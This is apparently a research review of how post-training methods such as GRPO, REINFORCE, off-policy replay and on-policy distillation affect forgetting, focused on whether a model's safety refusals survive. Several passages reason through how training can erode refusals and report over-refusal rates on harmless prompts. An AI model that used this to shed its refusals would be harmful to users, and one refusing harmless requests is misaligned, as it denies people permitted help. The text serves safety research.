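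$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,a)^2\,\big(\mathcal{R}(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)) - \mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}})\big)\Big].$$

This term compares the risk of training on the model's own responses with the risk of training on the supplied answer, so an effect of on-policy data would appear here. Lai and colleagues treat the term as small when the model is reasonably accurate. That is plausible for single-word answers, but not for long solutions that a teacher and a student would word differently. Because the theorem neglects this term, it doesn't rule out the on-policy explanation.

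### REINFORCE against GRPO

Chen and colleagues replied with an experiment on REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient algorithm, which uses the raw reward instead of an advantage estimate. When the reward is 1 or 0, this also removes negative examples, so the algorithm is essentially 1–0 Reinforce. Its average squared weight is $p$, the probability of a correct answer, which approaches SFT's value of 1 as the model improves. If the size of the weights protected old skills, REINFORCE should cause almost as much forgetting as SFT when trained on questions the model usually gets right. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points.

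| Model and trained task | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The MMLU runs are the best evidence against the variance explanation. With REINFORCE, Llama 8B gained 8.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on average on other tasks, whereas with SFT it gained slightly more but lost 38.5 points on those tasks. The Countdown runs are much weaker evidence because Llama gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, and a model that has barely learned a new task has had little chance to forget old ones.

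On IFEval, REINFORCE caused more forgetting than GRPO, although Chen and colleagues describe forgetting under the two algorithms as similarly low. With Llama, the two had almost the same gain, but REINFORCE lost more than twice as much. With Qwen, REINFORCE gained a third as much as GRPO and still lost more. One possible cause is that REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of every correct response after the model has learned a question. These updates cancel on average, but not in any one batch. GRPO makes no update from the reward when all five responses in a group are correct. The advantage estimate therefore doesn't seem necessary for most of the protection against forgetting, though it may add some on certain tasks. Separate safety scores would show whether Llama's extra loss of 4.3 points under REINFORCE included refusals.

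### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the most obvious candidate because it is meant to limit drift. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0 on all four models and all three tasks. Removing the penalty made little difference to gain or drop, except when they trained the Llama models on IFEval, where it led to a worse trade-off between the two.

That exception deserves more attention. IFEval prompts are ordinary requests with added demands on the form of the answer, so they are closer to what users send to a chat model than multiple-choice questions or number puzzles are. The penalty acts only on responses to training prompts, so it may protect a model's conversational habits, perhaps including its refusals, mainly when those prompts resemble conversation. This is a guess from one pair of models and one task, but applying the penalty to responses to everyday requests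 during arithmetic training could test it.

The coefficient of 0.05 was also small compared with the reward, so the result doesn't show what a stronger penalty would do. The GRPO runs of Shenfeld and colleagues had no penalty, so they are better evidence that on-policy training can do without one.

Lai and colleagues removed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Average accuracy over their seven tasks was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times to get runs that converged. The averages therefore leave out the failed attempts. Even in the successful runs, removing the penalty hurt one general skill, measured by POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in a picture. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored 86.6% before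 training, 88.5% after GRPO with the penalty and 74.2% after GRPO without it. When it answered directly, it scored 87.6% after GRPO without the penalty. Removing a penalty can thus greatly change one behaviour under one kind of prompt while barely changing the average, and refusals might respond in the same way.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found substantial forgetting with several reinforcement-learning methods on image-and-text tasks chosen to be new to the model. According to the paper, how much performance drops on an old task depends on how far the policy has moved on that task's prompts. The usual KL penalty measures movement on the current task's prompts, so it may miss this movement.

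### Random and denser rewards

In the experiments so far, the reward was nearly always for a correct answer. Random rewards remove that information while keeping on-policy sampling. If the reward is unrelated to the response, the average update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. Individual updates are not zero, however, and they don't shrink toward zero as training continues. Random numbers between 0 and 1 almost always differ within a group, so GRPO keeps raising the probability of some responses and lowering that of others.

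In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on such rewards, using either 100 maths prompts or 10,000 prompts on many subjects. Training on the broad set raised output entropy and damaged the models' capabilities, while training on the narrow set could improve performance within its domain. Clay and colleagues argue that rewarding all behaviour equally pushes a model towards random output. But equal rewards don't push a model in any direction on average, so the damage more likely comes from accumulated noise. Under either explanation, a model can lose abilities while training only on its own fresh responses. The study tested reasoning, not refusals, and its two prompt sets differed in size as well as breadth.

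The same work suggests that the reward affects how much on-policy training can change a model. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models to write a particular line from a film. When only the exact line earned a reward, Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, never learned it. When partly correct attempts also earned some reward, models could learn a line they had almost never produced before. Sampling from the model keeps each training step close to what the model already does, but rewarding partial progress can make many small steps add up to a large change.

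Most other work on random rewards measures only what the model gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the later checkpoint's arithmetic score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Runs that differed only by chance ended far apart, so anyone who measures refusals after this kind of training will need many runs.

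*Denser ≠ Better* compares forgetting under GRPO and SDPO, the on-policy self-distillation method in which a teacher supplies a target for every token. After maths training, SDPO with a fixed teacher had raised the score on competition problems by 23.7 points, compared with 12.0 for GRPO. But SDPO also lowered the score on a logic test by 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 for GRPO. The gap grew when training continued through science, tool use and coding. SDPO ended at 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% at the start, while GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. The two methods are imperfectly matched because SDPO had the larger early gain, and SDPO changes the content of the training signal as well as its density. Still, the results show that training on the model's own responses can cause very different amounts of forgetting, depending on the method.

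### What the reward is for

Models trained on-policy without negative examples, an advantage estimate or a weak KL penalty still forgot far less than models trained with SFT in the same studies. These components all affect how the reward enters the update. The experiments provide much less evidence about the effect of changing what is rewarded. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model for predicting what will happen next in its environment instead of for completing the task. Its on-policy training also caused less forgetting than SFT, but predicting the next state is a harmless goal, just as solving a math problem is.

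Reversing the reward would be a more revealing test. If wrong answers earn 1 and right answers earn 0, every GRPO advantage changes sign. With the same starting model and samples, the first update has the same size but the opposite direction. To a first approximation, its effect on any refusal also reverses, so if rewarding correct arithmetic makes a particular refusal slightly less likely, rewarding incorrect arithmetic makes it slightly more likely. Sampling from the current model may limit the size of the change, but it can't by itself determine whether refusals become stronger or weaker.

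None of these studies reports refusals after training on the same prompts with correct, reversed and random rewards. If refusals survived equally well under all three, that would be strong evidence that on-policy sampling protects them. If they survived only with correct rewards, the protection would depend on the task. A reward can also conflict directly with safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that under GRPO, earlier safety training could reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the training environment.

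## Reinforcement learning on old or borrowed samples

In nearly every run so far that used a reward in its updates, the model also sampled its own responses. In off-policy reinforcement learning, a reward still determines which responses become more or less probable, but an older version of the model or a different model wrote them. If a safety-trained model kept its refusals as well after this training as after ordinary GRPO, fresh sampling could not be what protects them. Shenfeld and colleagues did not run this test. Their offline method with negative examples was SimPO, and they acknowledge that they did not study algorithms that keep generating new responses but train on old ones.

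### How training samples grow old

Most off-policy training of language models is done to save time. *AsyncOPD* (2026) explains that synchronous reinforcement learning finishes a whole batch of responses before updating the model's weights, so hardware often sits idle until the longest response is done. Asynchronous systems let some machines write responses while others update the weights, which means the weights can change before a response is used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that happen while a response is being written from those that happen while the finished response waits in a queue. In long coding tasks, one response may take minutes and another days.

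A replay buffer stores finished responses so that the model can train on them more than once. This appeals most to developers of agents that search the web or call other programs, because collecting the agents' responses can take over 70% of the training time. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, prioritised the responses expected to teach the model most, but reduced each response's priority exponentially as it aged. Without that reduction, prioritised replay consistently made results worse.

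Offline methods such as DPO and SimPO go furthest and generate nothing new during training. A policy-gradient loss can run on a fixed set of responses too. OAPL, the method of *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), lies between these and asynchronous training. It refreshes the sampler only occasionally and replaces the policy gradient with a regression that brings the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

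$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \hat{V}(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the responses, $\hat{V}(x)$ is a benchmark computed from the rewards of all responses to the same question, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move. A response whose reward exceeds the benchmark should become more probable under the new model than it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

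### Importance sampling

The usual correction for old samples is importance sampling. If responses come from a sampler $q$ but we want an average over the current policy $\pi$, we can multiply each term by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

Suppose an old version of the model answered "What is 17 × 6?" correctly 25% of the time, and the current version does so 50% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For simplicity, all right answers count as one outcome and all wrong answers as another. If the old version wrote 100 answers and 25 were right, their average reward is 0.25, which is too low for the current model. The ratio of the current model's probability to the old one's is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for a right answer and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for a wrong one. Weighting the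 rewards by these ratios gives 25 × 2/100 = 0.5, the correct average for the current model.

The price is noise. Ma and colleagues measure it by the effective sample size, the number of fresh samples that would be equally informative:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}[\pi/q]}$$

In the example, the 100 old answers are worth 75 fresh ones. If the current model were right 90% of the time, they would be worth only 31. The loss is much greater for real responses because the ratios of their tokens multiply. If the current model makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more probable than the sampler did, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. Practical methods therefore usually apply each token's ratio separately and limit its size, as GRPO does with clipping. This reduces the noise but makes the average update inexact again.

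If old responses were corrected with exact importance ratios and samples were unlimited, they would produce the same average update as fresh ones, provided that the sampler could have written everything the current model writes. The model would then forget its refusals to the same extent however old its training data were. An experiment on stale samples therefore tests the effect of the sampler only to the extent that the correction is incomplete, and its result is hard to interpret unless we know which correction it used.

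### How much staleness training tolerates

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared corrections on school maths problems, using each batch of responses for 32 consecutive updates of a 1B model. On-policy training reached an accuracy of 52.6%. Two methods that clip the ratio reached between 52.1% and 53.8%. With no correction, the two runs reached 48.1% and 49.1%. The textbook correction, which puts no limit on the ratio, did no better, at 48.0% and 46.3%.

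Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, used each set of responses for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four. Ordinary GRPO still improved the model, but by less. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 47.3% to 41.8%, because clipping discarded much of the useful training signal in the old responses. Looser clipping improved early learning but later caused a collapse.

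Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Once training has made the first part of a wrong answer very improbable, GRPO can keep lowering the probability of the tokens after it, even though the current model would almost never reach them. Dropping such responses from the update while keeping the looser clipping raised the score to 48.0%.

One of their runs comes close to the experiment needed to answer the question about refusals. It took all 4,096 updates on responses that the starting model had written before training, and reached 45.7%. Unlike in Self-SFT, the reward still lowered the probability of wrong answers throughout. Tian and colleagues tested only maths and coding, but one could repeat the run with a safety-trained model, compare it with a run that differs only in using fresh samples, and count refusals after both.

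### Why replayed updates collapse

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every sampled response (rollout) from a reinforcement-learning run and tried to repeat the run from them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 1,000 steps, with 4,096 responses per step, using MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that gives more weight to hard questions. They then returned to the original model and repeated the same updates on the same responses in the same order.

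If computers repeated every calculation exactly, the second run would match the first. But small differences in arithmetic and other random variation made the runs diverge, and the replayed model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance sampling with ratios capped at 2 prevented this collapse until about step 600, when the score dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

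Sheng and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the average update for a question into two parts. Let $\pi_t$ be the model that wrote the batch, $p_t$ its success rate, $\pi_t^+$ its distribution over correct responses only, and $\hat{\pi}$ the model that now trains on the batch. The update moves $\hat{\pi}$ in the direction that increases

$$w_t\, p_t \Big[ -\text{KL}(\pi_t^+ \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) + \text{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) \Big],$$

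where $w_t$ is the weight that the algorithm gives the question. The first term pulls the replayed model towards the correct responses. The other term comes from subtracting the average reward, and it pushes the replayed model away from the model that wrote the batch. On-policy, the push is zero, because $\hat{\pi}$ and $\pi_t$ are the same. Once they differ slightly, it can widen the difference.

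A single token shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer has begun with a fatal mistake, so every continuation has an advantage of −0.25, and the next word is either "so" or "thus". The model that wrote the archive chose each word half the time, but the replayed model now gives "so" a probability of 0.6. On average, the update changes the score of "so" in proportion to

$$-0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = +0.025.$$

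This increases the probability of a word that was already too probable, although the choice of word has no effect on the reward. The gap grows, which makes the next update larger. After a good opening with an advantage of +0.75, the same calculation gives −0.075, which narrows the gap.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this component of the update "drift". In their small experiments with a number puzzle, fully offline training was stable only when no response had a negative weight. But when they kept copying the trained model's parameters back to a slightly distorted sampler, training with only positive weights was the least stable, because the model learned to imitate a distorted copy of itself and the errors accumulated with each new copy. Subtracting the expected drift at each token made training much steadier. Sheng and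 colleagues also tried this correction, using a smaller model learning school maths. Even when they combined it with importance sampling, the replay eventually fell behind the original run.

The collapse does not always happen. When Sheng and colleagues replayed MaxRL updates for an image classifier, the classifier finished within 0.6 percentage points of the original. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row instead of a single label, which may give small differences more opportunity to build up.

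### The same archive without rewards

Sheng and colleagues then discarded the rewards and took one SFT update on each archived batch, in the original order, training on every response whether it was right or wrong. The student closely followed the original run's learning curve, with an average gap during training of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across four benchmarks of maths, science and logic. The method also recovered the final performance of runs that had used GRPO and RLOO.

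The table gives the gap from the original run's final performance, in percentage points. Each gap is an average over pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, for values of $k$ from 1 to 32.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | All batches, in order | Final batch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME25 (harder maths) | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
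| Qwen3-1.7B, Knights and Knaves (logic) | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

SFT succeeds here because it pulls the student towards the model that wrote each batch, which corrects small differences instead of widening them. The student also stays about one step behind the original run, so each batch comes from a model very similar to it. The experiment is therefore off-policy, since another model wrote the responses, but their distribution is close to what the student would produce itself.

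All three students saw the same responses once each, but in different orders, and what they had learned by the end depended heavily on which responses came last. With the batches in reverse order, the student's MATH-500 score rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, close to the original run's final score, then fell back to about 57% as the student trained on earlier and earlier responses. With the batches shuffled, the score levelled off below the original run's.

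Sheng and colleagues trained the starting Qwen model repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches, which contained 4,096 responses, and came within one point of the original run on each of the three benchmarks in the table. The smaller SmolLM2 model needed the last 50 batches to get that close. A model learning to solve mazes succeeded 15.7% of the time after training on the final batch alone, 24.7% after training on the last ten, and 25.2% after the original run.

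These results offer a way to test whether preserving refusals depends on how the model changes during training or on its final distribution. Training on the whole archive changes the student in many small steps, while training on the final batch makes it imitate a distant model from the start. Both reach nearly the same maths performance. If only the gradual training preserved refusals, the steady supply of nearly fresh samples would matter. If both did, the model's final distribution would be the better explanation.

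Sheng and colleagues did not test refusals. They worked mostly with base models, which have had no safety training and so have no trained refusals to lose. They tested some skills outside the training task, including general knowledge and graduate-level science, but a base model can improve on many benchmarks when it learns to answer in a sensible form. For instance, reinforcement learning on logic puzzles alone raised the Qwen model's average maths score from 36.2% to 43.5%, and a gain like that could easily hide some forgetting.

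### Reward information inside the samples

The student matched the original run without using the reward because the reward had already shaped the archive. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. The first batch contains about 25% correct answers, and SFT on all of them teaches the student nothing on average, because it already answers that way. The rewards then raise the original run's success rate to, say, 27%, so the next batch contains more correct answers and SFT on it moves the student towards 27%. By the end, perhaps 90% of the archived answers are correct, and the student can imitate them.

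Imitation could transmit the loss of refusals in the same way. In the earlier example, the starting model sometimes declines computer-security questions, and the checker marks refusals as wrong. Early batches would contain some refusals and later ones almost none. A student trained on the archive would learn to stop refusing, even though its own updates never used a reward. The same could happen in any SFT run on answers saved from reinforcement learning.

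Controlling for this would require an archive of samples from a run with random or reversed rewards. Training one student on that archive and another on an archive from a run with correct rewards, using the same SFT loss, would show how much of the effect on refusals reached the student through the samples. Removing the reward from the student's loss can't show this.

### Staleness and refusals

A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that varies staleness in reinforcement learning and measures refusals or forgetting in general. The studies of stale training measure stability and accuracy on tasks similar to the training task. Chen and colleagues suggest that approximately on-policy data, including data from asynchronous sampling, could reduce forgetting more efficiently. Their closest evidence comes from Iterative-SFT, and they did not vary staleness in reinforcement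 learning.

The closest theoretical work is by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, who include OAPL in their model of one old and one new mode. OAPL trains the model toward a reweighted copy of its frozen sampler, so how much of the old mode it can keep depends on how much the sampler still had. Using the starting model as the sampler therefore helps preserve the old mode. But each refresh replaces the sampler with a model that may already have lost some of that mode, and the losses can add up over a long run.

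They also examine mixing examples of the old behaviour into training. If the old mode has only 1% of the model's probability, a batch of 64 fresh samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and the update may then fail to account for it. Drawing 10% of the batch from the old mode cuts that chance to 0.06%. The importance ratios stay below 1.12, so the correction adds little noise. For refusals, this would mean mixing in harmful requests and the starting model's refusals. That is a deliberate safeguard, so it wouldn't explain why arithmetic training alone preserves refusals.

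It is hard to predict whether stale arithmetic samples would weaken refusals. They come from a model closer to the starting point, and the positive part of the drift pulls the current model back in that direction. The negative part pushes the model away, and an unstable run could damage every behaviour at once. A model trained on stale samples can also learn less, as Tian and colleagues found for ordinary GRPO, so the comparison would have to use runs with matched task gain.

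Samples from another model can also weaken the protection that safety training provides. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* points out that on-policy training can reinforce only what the model already generates, so safety training can act as a buffer by making harmful responses unlikely to appear in the training data. Samples from an earlier version of the same safety-trained model would probably provide much the same buffer. Samples from a model without safety training would not, and a reward could then reinforce harmful text that the safety-trained model would almost never write. An experiment on refusals should therefore vary the age of the samples separately from which model wrote them.

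## On-policy training without a task reward

A model that trains on its own fresh responses needs some information about the task, but that information can come from a source other than a reward. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) generates responses, and a second model (the teacher) provides probabilities that are used to score each token.

### A grade for every token

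Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's post from October 2025, sets out the procedure. The student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training program feeds the response to the teacher, which writes nothing itself, and reads off the probability the teacher gives to each token after the same preceding text. Each token then gets its own advantage,

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

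where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, and an ordinary policy-gradient step follows. Averaged over the tokens the student might have chosen, $-A_t$ is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at that position, so the update moves the student towards the teacher along the student's own text.

Suppose the student answers "What is 17 × 6?" with "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so the answer is 108." If the student gave "48" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token has an advantage of −5.7. The final "108" has an advantage near zero, because both models give it a high probability after 60 and 48. GRPO would have penalised every token in the response equally. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to treat the question as plain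 arithmetic, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer.

In on-policy distillation, every advantage is exactly zero once student and teacher agree. In SFT on a model's own samples, the updates cancel only on average, so each batch can still change the model. Thinking Machines tested this by sampling Qwen3-32B's responses to a broad set of chat prompts and running SFT on them with the same model. The model had no new task to learn, but its instruction following got worse at any practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training soon becomes off-policy. Some of the forgetting in Self-SFT may have the same cause.

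On-policy distillation can also restore lost behavior, with the starting model as the teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When the company mixed in 30% chat data that Qwen3-8B had written itself, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, then raised the score to 83% without erasing what the model had learned from the documents. The same method might restore refusals if the prompts included harmful requests, but the company measured only instruction following and knowledge.

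### The same model with a demonstration

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt. In SDFT, which Joshi and colleagues later retested, that text is an expert's demonstration $c$ for the same question. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, let the student answer from the question alone and then compare the two distributions at each position over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

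$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}$$

In practice, the forward KL, which takes the teacher's distribution as its first argument, gave better results. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

This removes the answer checker but keeps a form of reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the update equals a policy-gradient step whose reward is the amount by which the demonstration raises a response's log-probability. This reward differs from an answer checker's in its source and in how often the model receives it.

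A teacher of this kind stays fairly close to the starting model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. With demonstrations, it was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. The table gives accuracy on each new task, followed by the average on the six older benchmarks that *RL's Razor* also used.

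| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair by distillation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot much less. It still caused some damage that isn't visible in the averages, as the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 after SDFT on chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues also chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way makes SFT forget more than necessary.

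To separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the teacher, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student offline on text written by SDFT's teacher, once with SFT and once with a KL loss. Both offline versions learned tool use less well than SDFT. This is good evidence that fresh sampling helps a model learn a new task, but it doesn't show how much each version forgot.

As a side effect of the training, students sometimes began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. They learned this from the teacher, and leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed it. Those tokens usually determine whether a response is a refusal, so leaving them out might also protect refusals, though nobody seems to have tested this.

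Changing the teacher during training can harm the student. When *Denser ≠ Better* moved SDPO's teacher 5% of the way towards the student at every update, the model collapsed after the third of four successive tasks. In training on maths alone, replacing the continual changes with a matched refresh every ten updates raised the score on competition problems from 34.4% to 55.0%. *Denser ≠ Better* also found that the largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. If refusals follow that pattern, training on computer-security questions would put them at greater risk than training on arithmetic.

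### SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation side by side

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, a small study published in May, Nie (2026) compared the three kinds of training. A state is a prompt together with the text written so far, which comes from a data set in SFT and from the student in the other two methods. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on school maths (GSM8K) and measured its retention ratio, which is the score after training divided by the score before, averaged over TruthfulQA and part of MMLU.

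| Run | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 1.00 |
| Stress SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 0.83 |
| Distillation from mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 | 0.98 |
| Distillation from stress SFT | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 0.99 |

The stress run used five epochs and a high learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to provoke forgetting. The resulting model was worse at everything, including the maths it had trained on. A student trained with this damaged model as its teacher beat it on all three tests. Nie argues that part of the teacher's weakness came from the states it tended to reach, which the student avoided by training on its own samples.

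The comparison does not include a student trained on text written by the damaged teacher, which would be the most direct test of this argument. Without that run, it remains possible that the student retained more than the teacher simply because it moved only part of the way towards it. This would explain the two retention scores, which lie between the teacher's and the untrained model's, but not the maths score, which is higher than both.

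Mild SFT gained more on maths than reinforcement learning did and retained slightly more, so off-policy training did harm here only at extreme settings.

The distillation that produced the 0.95 also differs from the per-token method described above. Nie had the teacher generate short continuations of the student's unfinished answers and trained the student on those, so the states came from the student but the target tokens came from the teacher. When the student was instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities one token at a time, its maths score fell to 4.0%. The study used one 0.6B base model, one training task and two retention tests, so it supports a hypothesis more than a general result. It did not test refusals.

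### Teaching refusals on-policy

Self-distillation can be used for safety training as well as maths. Reasoning models often answer harmful requests, and training them to refuse tends to make them worse at reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called OPSA to reduce this loss. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model. For harmful requests, its prompt includes an instruction to refuse, and for harmless ones, an instruction to help. The student is given only the request, writes a response, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities along that response.

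The off-policy counterpart comes from *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The starting model writes refusals under a similar instruction, a safety classifier removes the failures, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Fu and colleagues ran both methods on the same prompts, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Each cell gives the rate of harmful responses, the rate of refusing harmless requests and average accuracy on reasoning and coding, all as percentages.

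| Model | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe (off-policy) | OPSA (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 19.0 / 14.8 / 44.3 | 15.4 / 6.4 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 13.8 / 4.6 / 67.8 | 3.9 / 11.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 1.1 / 8.1 / 83.3 | 1.9 / 6.2 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 42.0 / 13.9 / 57.6 | 32.3 / 6.3 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 10.0 / 8.0 / 71.1 | 8.8 / 4.1 / 71.8 |

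OPSA preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe in all five models, by 3.0 points on average, and usually refused fewer harmless requests. On-policy sampling is only one possible reason. OPSA also compares whole distributions, while ThinkSafe trains on single sampled tokens, and OPSA doesn't use the classifier. Only OPSA's teacher is instructed to help with harmless requests, which could by itself reduce needless refusals. Training on saved responses with OPSA's loss and teacher would isolate the effect of sampling. On-policy training also doesn't always do better. Lee and colleagues found that ThinkSafe made Qwen3-0.6B safer than GRPO, an on-policy method, with comparable reasoning and in about a seventh of the time.

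In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the sampling and the loss fixed and changed only the teacher's instruction. With a weak instruction, the student, Qwen3-0.6B, still gave harmful responses to 73.0% of requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With a strict instruction, the rate was 5.1%, but refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 23.5%. The student wrote its own responses in both cases, so the content of the teacher's signal determined how often it refused.

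The token grades also show that refusals are decided at the start of a response. Before training, the gap between teacher and student was largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty, with peaks at words such as "Here" and "Sure". This supports the idea that arithmetic training could damage refusals by changing how responses begin.

### Whose harmless answers

In *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues ran a closely matched test. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, which in one version made it refuse 74% of 250 safe prompts that merely look dangerous. To counter this, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data. The trained model then refused 15.2% of the safe prompts when another model had written the answers, and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them. With a different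 set of refusal data, the figures were 25.2% and 4.4%.

This comparison is unusually useful because both runs pulled the model towards the frozen starting model's probabilities on the harmless examples, and only the text differed. However, López-Ávila and colleagues checked that Qwen's own answers were not refusals but did not check the outside answers, so they don't claim to have isolated the cause. Two random seeds also differed by as much as 8 points on this measure in other runs, so the 10-point fall is less secure than the 21-point one. Harmful responses rose modestly when the model's own answers replaced the outside ones. The starting model generated these answers before training, so the comparison tests the effect of who wrote the text, not the effect of sampling new answers during training.

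Both this test and OPSA train a model to refuse, then measure the effect on reasoning or on responses to harmless requests. A developer who trains a safe model on arithmetic is in the reverse situation. A method that teaches refusals without hurting maths won't necessarily preserve refusals during arithmetic training, because the prompts, the responses and the direction of the updates are all different.

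### Refusals after later training

The most direct evidence still comes from Joshi and colleagues, who found that SDFT kept more refusals than SFT after bar-exam training and slightly fewer after chemistry training. A teacher's scores can also protect refusals without on-policy sampling. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado protected them by applying a distillation penalty to supplied safety examples, but the penalty also raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 5.1 points.

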